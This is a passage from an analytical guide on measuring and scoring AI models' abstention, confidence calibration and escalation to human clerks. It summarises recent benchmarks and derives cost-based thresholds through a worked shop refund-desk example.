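| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 14.8% |
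| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% |

The researchers report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention, measured by the difference between the two rates, by an average of 28.7% compared with using a cut-off. Quality fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. A shop with a stronger model might therefore do as well without I-CALM, by asking the model for a confidence figure and choosing a cut-off.

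With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Removing the points from the prompt raised the share it answered to 76% and the share of those answers that were wrong to 43%. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many answers that would have been right. Removing the principles raised the share of wrong answers to 42%.

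Threats did very little. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) includes a prompt in which the user pleads that mistakes will lead to prison and a fine, and a shop might write a similar one. Using the points without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, and the share of GPT-5 mini's errors that were intercepted went from 48% to 47%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, that share rose to 78%, but the share of correct answers withheld also rose, from 10% to 32%.

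A model that maximised its expected points would behave very differently. Under the original terms, it would answer only if its chance of being right, p, exceeded 70%, because p − (1 − p) must be greater than 0.4. The 100-point penalty would raise that threshold above 99%. With 40 points for abstaining, it would never answer. Announced points can make GPT-5 mini more cautious, but they can't set its caution to a chosen level.

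One limit of the test is that its questions had short factual answers, while a forced guess at the refund desk requires the model to work out a whole refund. The guess is also meaningful only where a right decision exists, so the shop should leave out requests with a missing fact. The researchers also said in their prompts that a guess would follow, which may affect how readily a model abstains. The shop can avoid this by asking for the guess only after the model has abstained.

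### AbstentionBench and its successors

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered directly. The questions come from 20 datasets and cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the context from ordinary problems. A model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

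Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set. Larger versions of Llama did no better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Their working often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Counting those doubts as abstentions didn't solve the problem, because it also produced more false alarms.

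A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. These models are all old now, but later benchmarks have found similar problems in newer ones. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models that direct robots, higher reasoning effort reduced abstention in the GPT-5.4 family. Ren and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version on hard mathematics, but scored 0 for admitting its own limits, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. The effect may be avoidable, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such an improvement. A buyer should test abstention at the reasoning setting it will use, because a setting that raises accuracy may lower abstention.

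AgentAbstain, the paired test by Liu and colleagues, extends this work to agents. On average, models passed 67% of the pairs in which the agent lacked a suitable tool, but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. When the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the evidence from a tool in 74% of the failures and carried on anyway. Models declined about as often when a task would change records (63%) as when it would only produce a report (62%). The refund desk therefore can't assume that a model will be more careful when money is involved.

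### Escalation in simulated healthcare work

A model may recognise a problem and still choose the wrong response to it. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented episodes, such as a request to refill a thyroid prescription. In each episode, the model had to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate, and had to state its confidence. In the refill example, it should answer if the prescription record is complete, ask if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient then reports symptoms of an overactive thyroid.

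Each of 40 scenarios had a clean version and four altered ones. The results below come from the 320 episodes kept for testing, 100 of which required escalation. The models had a checklist with instructions to look for problems and a warning that missed escalations were worse than unnecessary ones.

| Model | Right action, clean | Fact missing | Outdated summary | Conflict | Late warning sign | Escalations missed | AUROC of confidence |
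|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% | 0.48 |

Results on clean episodes poorly predicted results on the other episodes. Qwen3-1.7B did as well as Qwen3-4B on clean episodes but missed more than twice as many escalations. Llama-3.2-3B responded with a clarification request in 70% of the episodes that required escalation. Gemma-3-4B received two contradictory potassium results and identified the danger in its written reason, but abstained with 95% confidence.

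Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 for every model and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The researchers found no confidence cut-off that improved on the models' own choices for any of the five. The checklist reduced Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations from 48% to 32%, but it raised Gemma-3-4B's from 36% to 48% because the model asked for clarification where it had previously escalated.

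Adding rules that searched the text for warning signs cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. But the rules depended on exact phrases, so they matched "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea". When the researchers reworded 30 such phrases, the rules matched none. A refund desk that escalated every message containing "fraud" would have the same weakness.

The models were small, and a single author who was not a clinician decided which actions were right, so the rates don't predict how a leading model would behave in a hospital. The shop can still easily copy the design. It can take one refund request, remove a fact, add a contradiction or let a worrying message arrive late, and check whether the model's action changes as it should.

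### Warning signs

Listing a model's confidence values can show whether it repeats the same few most of the time, which is a common problem. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, and no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group. Across the six models, the values still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so repeated values are a reason to check discrimination but don't prove that it is absent.

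Changing the confidence scale may help slightly. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right and wrong answers a little better on a scale of 0 to 20. When Zong and colleagues tried that scale with GPT-4o mini, calibration did not improve.

It is a more serious problem if the model abstains as often on easy cases as on hard ones. To check for this, the shop can compare how often the model abstains on requests it always gets right when forced to guess with how often it abstains on those it gets wrong. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about images, some of which could not be answered because an object was hidden from view. No model both abstained on more than 55% of these unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of its abstentions.

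A model can also hedge on everything. Gemma-3-4B chose the right action in 97% of the healthcare episodes with a missing fact, but in only 53% of the clean ones. At the refund desk, comparing the incomplete requests with their intact copies would reveal this. If the model asks for another photo in 19 of the 20 incomplete requests and in 15 of the 20 intact ones, its asking is only weak evidence that a photo is missing.

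## Scoring accuracy and failure style together

At the refund desk, the most accurate model may not be the best on failure style or stated uncertainty. One model may decide more requests correctly, while another makes fewer mistakes because it leaves more requests to the clerks. To rank them, the shop has to decide how much worse a wrong decision is than no decision. Ranking by accuracy treats a wrong decision and no decision as equally bad, because both score zero.

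### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this kind of grading helps explain why models still make confident false statements, known as hallucinations. OpenAI's 2025 summary for general readers, which has the same title, gives the example of a question about a stranger's birthday. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, and "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that doesn't. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they may favour models that guess.

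Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could get a lower grade than a fair answer with made-up facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing rather than greater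 knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, and the system abstained if the answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. The safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy, so a team that judged it by accuracy alone would have rejected it, but it raised all four models' scores when the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. The experiment shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, though not that developers have trained models to guess because of it. Either way, a buyer who ranks models by accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses.

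### The rule and its derivation

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t between 0 and 1, stating it in the prompt, and scoring each answer as follows:

- A right answer earns 1 point.
- Abstaining earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when

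p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

| t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Best policy for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always guess. |
| 0.5 | 1 | Answer if more likely right than wrong. |
| 0.75 | 3 | Answer if more than 75% likely to be right. |
| 0.9 | 9 | Answer if more than 90% likely to be right. |

Suppose the model is 70% sure that a customer should get $40. At t = 0.5, paying has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model should pay. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), so the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and the model should pass the request to a clerk.

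An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, you should answer only when you are more than 75% likely to be right. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 1 − t for declining to classify something. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have also deducted marks for wrong answers.

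Kalai and colleagues also recommend telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If nobody states it, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit a different job, and a benchmark can't rank them fairly.

Over many cases, the average score depends on two quantities. One is coverage, the share of cases where the model's decision stands without a person reviewing it. The other is accuracy on those cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give the relation for a rescaled version of the rule. On the scale used here it becomes

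average score = coverage × (accuracy when answering − t) / (1 − t)

The score is therefore positive only if the model's accuracy on the cases it answers exceeds t. A model that always abstains scores 0, so if the model's score is negative, the shop would do better to leave everything to its clerks.

### Models that ignore the stated penalty

The rule rewards a model for comparing its chance of being right with t, but many models don't do this. In the I-CALM experiments, raising the announced penalty from 1 point to 100 barely affected GPT-5 mini. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same with ten models and penalties from 0.1 to 100. Even at 100 points, the models still answered almost everything. Also instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made no real difference.

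Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which all abstained more as t rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Even a sharp rise in abstention may be unrelated to the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models at several thresholds. At a threshold t of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one point. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, on 40% of the questions in the worst case. A model that compared a fixed estimate of its chances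 of being right with t would never do that.

The refund desk can run the same check before it relies on a threshold in its instructions. It gives the model the same requests at t = 0.5 and at t = 0.9, and counts the requests that the model declined to decide at 0.5 but decided at 0.9. More than a few such cases would suggest that the model is reacting to the wording.

If the model fails this check, the shop can use separate software that passes a request to a clerk whenever the model's stated confidence is below t. Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and it raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten still scored less than they would have by declining every question, because their stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration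 error of about 50 points.

The shop therefore has to correct the confidence figures on its own cases first, and the correction may not carry over to other work. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge which of a model's answers to release. On the trivia questions it was trained for, the component released 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own confidence released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set of questions, the trained component still beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstained. Moon also found that a threshold calibrated on one set of questions did worse on another. The shop would need to retest a threshold that works for refunds before using it for warranty claims.

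The rule is still useful for grading if a model ignores t. The shop can leave the penalty out of the prompt, grade the results with it, and learn how well the model's ordinary behaviour suits a job where mistakes are that serious. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is closer to normal use, since people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis uses a fixed penalty in its benchmark of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no web search or other tools, and the instructions told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then labelled each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). Three measures follow:

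accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the same penalty as in Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5. Scores range from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth when the index launched.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get right. A very accurate model can have a high rate because it leaves few such questions, so a few wrong answers can make up a large share of them. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines to answer 60 has a rate of 25%, although half of the answers it gives are wrong.

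In one example from the launch results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku to about 22%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 44% of the answers GPT-5 gave were right, compared with 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate and answered fewer questions, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right.

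Scores have risen steeply since then:

| | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest index | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Highest accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) |

The current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which calls the index a net score. Between the dates of the two columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version of the leaderboard with a score of 33. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the new version has 3,000 questions and drops earlier ones that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise.

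Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12/21), even though it leads on both other measures. The ranking depends on the penalty too. At t = 0.75, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 (79 − 3 × 12), and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it with just half of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, so a low rate doesn't seem to require much knowledge.

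These tests measure how well a model recalls facts from memory. At the refund desk, the facts are mostly in the file, so the shop can use the same scoring formulas but has to measure its own results.

### Two models at the refund desk

Suppose the shop leaves its held-out cases untouched and draws another 400 random requests from its logs to choose between two new models, A and B. To keep the example simple, each request's file contains enough information for a model to reach the right decision. If a necessary fact were missing, asking for it would be the right action and earn the full point. Model A decides all 400 requests, while model B abstains on 60.

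| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 344 | 320 |
| Wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| Accuracy when answering | 86% | 94.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 25% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 cases | 72 | 75 |
| Score at t = 0.75, per 100 cases | 44 | 65 |

Model A's score at t = 0.75 is (344 − 3 × 56) / 400, or 44 points per 100 cases, and model B's is (320 − 3 × 20) / 400, or 65. Model A is more accurate, but model B is ahead on every other measure. Its lead in score is 3 points when each mistake deducts one point and 21 when each mistake deducts three.

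With a small enough penalty, the ranking flips. Compared with model A, model B gives up 24 right decisions and avoids 36 wrong ones. The two models tie when 36 mistakes cost as much as 24 right decisions earn, which means a penalty of 2/3 of a point, or t = 0.4:

| t | Points lost for a wrong decision | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
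| 0.5 | 1 | 72 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 44 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −40 | 35 |

The 0.4 can be understood as model A's accuracy on the 60 requests that model B left undecided, supposing the models differ only on those requests. Model A decided all 60 and got 24 right, or 40%. The shop should prefer model A for these requests if it is content with that accuracy, and a clerk if it isn't.

This dependence on t is a fair objection to using the rule to rank models for everybody. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the thresholds in a public benchmark may be somewhat arbitrary. But the refund desk can work out its own t from what a wrong refund and a clerk's time cost. It may not need a precise figure, because model B scores higher whether t is 0.6 or 0.8.

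The 40% comes from only 60 requests, so the true tipping point could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.52. If the models differ only on those requests, model B's 3-point lead at t = 0.5 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could be luck. Its 21-point lead at t = 0.75 has a margin of about 9 points and is almost certainly not luck.

Penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. At t = 0.75, a grader that marks a correct decision wrong changes its score from +1 to −3. If the answer key is wrong for ten of the requests that model A decided correctly, the model's measured accuracy drops by 2.5 points and its score by 10. Abstentions score 0 even if the key is wrong, so a faulty key tends to hurt the model that decides more. Before rejecting model A, the shop should have a supervisor recheck the 56 decisions that the grader marked wrong.

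Model A may also be worth testing again with a confidence cut-off. If the shop withheld model A's 60 least confident decisions, and those included 36 of its 56 mistakes, its results would match model B's. The first comparison covers each model only at its current settings, and changing a cut-off is usually easier than changing models.

### A small table and a limit on severe failures

Any single score leaves out information the shop needs. A net score of 75 could come from model B's 320 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions, or from a model that gets 350 right and 50 wrong and never abstains. At t = 0.75, model B would score 65 and the second model would score 50. The shop can calculate the score for any t if it has all three counts, which it can't recover from a single score.

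The hallucination rate is especially misleading on its own. Suppose an update lets model B correctly decide 40 of the 60 requests it had abstained on. It now has 360 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions. It makes no more mistakes and gives the clerks less work, but its hallucination rate has doubled from 25% to 50%.

Combining measures into an overall score also requires choosing how to weight them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's general index of model ability counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the share of non-hallucinations separately, and gives accuracy twice the weight. Under that formula, model B would lead model A by 78 to 57, compared with a lead of only 3 points when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. A model that abstained on all 400 requests would score 33.

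A short table avoids most of these problems:

| What to report | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Counts of right, wrong and abstained | Anyone can recalculate the score for a different t. |
| Wrong decisions, split into flagged errors, unflagged errors and false successes | Each kind needs a different check. |
| Score at the shop's own t, with its margin of error | It ranks the models that remain. |
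| Severe failures, next to the limit | It rules models out. |

A flagged error can count as an abstention if the payment waited for a clerk, and as a wrong decision if it didn't.

Severe failures need their own line because the rule gives every mistake the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", partly because it leaves out how bad an error is. At t = 0.75, three correct kettle refunds make up for one payment of $5,000 to a stranger. Raising t doesn't solve this, because the penalty for a $5 mistake rises by the same amount.

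Some benchmarks give no credit for an attempt that contains a serious fault. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests office work across several simulated applications, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, however much of the work it finished. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, gives zero to any attempt that fails a check its designers marked as blocking. Both benchmarks average the results across tasks, though, so good work on other tasks can still offset a serious fault. A model that broke a guardrail in 2% of tasks would lose only about two points.

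A fixed limit on severe failures is stricter. Before testing, the shop decides how many it will accept, and it rejects any model that exceeds that number, whatever its score. It could set the limit at zero for the 40 rare and severe cases it chose. If model B then sent $5,000 to a new card in one of them, the shop would reject it despite its 65 points and would have to fix the fault and test again on fresh cases.

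Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that fails none of 40 cases could still fail up to 7.5% of the time, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. The shop should therefore keep the rule that sends every refund above $200 to a clerk, even if the model passes every case.

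## Setting the point at which a person takes over

The refund desk still has to choose the threshold t that it uses to score its models. It can calculate t from the cost of a clerk's time on one request and the cost of a wrong decision. Once the model is handling real requests, t also determines which ones go to a clerk.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the chance that the model's decision is right. If the decision goes through without review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × error cost. If a clerk takes over and always gets the answer right, the shop pays the review cost whatever p is. Review is cheaper when

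review cost < (1 − p) × error cost

Dividing by the error cost and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate when p < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

A clerk takes 8 minutes to handle a request from scratch, which costs the shop $4. If a wrong decision costs $20 on average, the threshold is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. When the model has a 70% chance of being right, letting it act has an expected loss of $6, so the shop should pay $4 for a clerk. At 90%, the expected loss is $2, so the model should act. A shop with these costs should also score its models at t = 0.8.

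*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) credits C. K. Chow with the first optimal rule of this kind, but notes that it is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The shop, however, only needs to know whether p is above the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the chance is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. The confidence figures therefore have to be most accurate near the threshold. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount and raises the expected cost. If a model overstates its chances by 10 points, an 80% threshold works like a 70% one.

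The threshold can be very different in other kinds of work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. By the formula, a moderator should take over only when the model's chance of being right is below 36%.

### Clerks who make mistakes

If clerks decide correctly with probability a, escalating a request costs the review plus (1 − a) × error cost. The rule becomes

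escalate when p < a − (review cost / error cost)

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule and concludes that no single threshold suits every decision. The refund desk's thresholds vary widely with the amount at stake:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if clerks are always right | Threshold if clerks are right 90% of the time |
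|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0% | Never escalate |
| $10 | 60% | 50% |
| $20 | 80% | 70% |
| $60 | 93% | 83% |
| $500 | 99% | 89% |

With 90% clerks the threshold never exceeds 90%, because above that point the model is more likely to be right than the clerk.

The threshold can also depend on which mistake the model might make. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In its main scenario, a missed warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm costs as much as 3. If reviewers make no mistakes, a prediction that the river is safe needs review when its chance of error exceeds 1%, while a warning needs review only above 33%. At the refund desk, wrongly refusing a loyal customer might cost more than wrongly paying her $15, so the model would need to be more confident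 to refuse a refund without review than to pay one.

The shop should measure *a* on the requests that it escalates, since clerks may find those harder than others. Yu and colleagues show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated cases. Their system escalated so many days that the model was right on about 93% of them, and simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered accuracy. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested a different escalation rule on 15 datasets, including credit and fraud records. Under the paper's standard costs, review saved money only if reviewers were wrong less than about 18% of the time.

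### Coverage and selective risk

Selective risk is the error rate among the covered cases, which are those the shop accepts from the model without review. In the comparison on 400 requests, model A decided all of them and got 56 wrong, so its coverage was 100% and its selective risk was 14%. Model B decided 340 and got 20 wrong, so its coverage was 85% and its selective risk was 5.9%.

To compare the models' costs, the shop has to include the 60 requests that model B left to the clerks. If the clerks make no mistakes, model A results in 56 errors and model B in 20 errors plus 60 reviews. Model B is then cheaper if the 36 errors it avoids would cost more than the 60 reviews, which means that an error has to cost more than 1.67 times as much as a review. If the clerks are right 90% of the time, they add 6 errors, so model B avoids only 30 and an error has to cost more than twice as much as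 a review. At $4 a review, the break-even costs per error are $6.67 and $8, so a shop that loses $20 per error should choose model B in either case.

The shop could also have clerks review some of the requests that model B was willing to decide. Suppose model B states a confidence for each of its 340 decisions, and the shop tries two cut-offs. Clerks are right 90% of the time and handle every escalated request from the beginning:

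| What clerks handle | Coverage | Selective risk | Total mistakes, including clerks' | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (model A) | 100% | 14.0% | 56 | $1,120 |
| Model B's 60 abstentions | 85% | 5.9% | 26 | $760 |
| Also decisions below 80% confidence | 70% | 2.9% | 20 | $880 |
| Also decisions below 90% confidence | 50% | 1.5% | 23 | $1,260 |
| Everything | 0% | – | 40 | $2,400 |

The risk–coverage curve for model B plots its selective risk against its coverage. Selective risk keeps falling as clerks take more of the work, but the total cost is lowest when they handle only the abstentions. The total number of mistakes also starts to rise again as clerks take more. Lowering coverage from 70% to 50% gives the clerks 80 more requests, and they make about 8 mistakes on these, compared with the model's 5.

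Lonkar notes that raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it may not reduce selective risk. If a model's confidence is unrelated to its correctness, reviewing its least confident decisions will leave selective risk about the same.

The best point on the curve also depends on how the clerks work. If they take 3 minutes to check the model's proposed refund, a review costs $1.50 and the threshold rises from 70% to 82.5%. The model was right on 80% of the requests in the third row that it would otherwise have decided alone, so reviewing them would now save money. This assumes the clerks are still right 90% of the time when they start from the model's proposal (see the next section).

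### When clerks are short of time

At 10,000 requests a month, model B's abstentions alone would take 200 hours of clerks' time. If the clerks have only 100 hours, the review budget is 750 requests, or 7.5%. Yu and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy is to rank requests by the expected saving from a review and to work down the list:

expected saving = (a − p) × error cost − review cost

If the model is 50% sure about a $5 refund and 85% sure about a $300 one, and clerks are right 90% of the time, reviewing the small refund loses $2 on average and reviewing the large one saves $11, even though the model is far more likely to be wrong about the small one. Each review on the list saves no more than the one before it, so the first hours of clerks' time are the most valuable. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the ranking should depend on whether a reviewer can still fix the mistake.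 A clerk can change a refund that is waiting for approval, but may not be able to recover one the model has already paid.

The cost of a review also includes the delay it causes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' workloads and finds that when a review makes other cases wait, it is worthwhile only at a higher risk of error. If each review at the refund desk delays other customers enough to cost the shop $2, the full review cost is $6, and the confidence threshold for a $20 error falls from 70% to 60%.

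The rule that a clerk handles every refund above $200 still applies. If clerks are right 90% of the time, the model could pay a $500 refund alone under the formula when it has a 95% chance of being right, but the shop's test has too few large refunds to check that 95%.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Some organisations may prefer to tell the model to decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer.

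Each model also got a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time:

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold | Model | Implicit threshold |
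|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% | 397B | 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B | 85% | Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick | 92% | 3.3 70B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means the fitted line stayed above a 50% escalation rate even for perfectly predictable cases. The instructions in this test didn't specify how bad an error was relative to a review, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But GPT-5-mini's would suit a job in which an error is about 2 times as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano's would suit one in which it is about 11 times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

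The researchers also removed the hints and used the escalation rates to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

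DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

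The researchers got better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which they had left out of the training. But it had not learned to judge its own accuracy. Without the hints, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When an error counted as much as four reviews, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

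A refund request doesn't come with such a hint, so the refund desk is better off using separate software to apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence.

### A threshold for IT tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) used a public set of 47,837 support tickets in eight categories. Its illustrative costs are 0 for a correct automatic routing, 1 for sending the ticket to a person, and 5 for a wrong routing, so the break-even threshold is 80%.

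The main system was a simple statistical classifier trained on 33,486 tickets. Gupta tried five thresholds on a separate set of 4,784 tickets, and the cheapest was 60%. These are the results on the 9,567 test tickets:

| Threshold | Routed automatically | Right among those | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 50% | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
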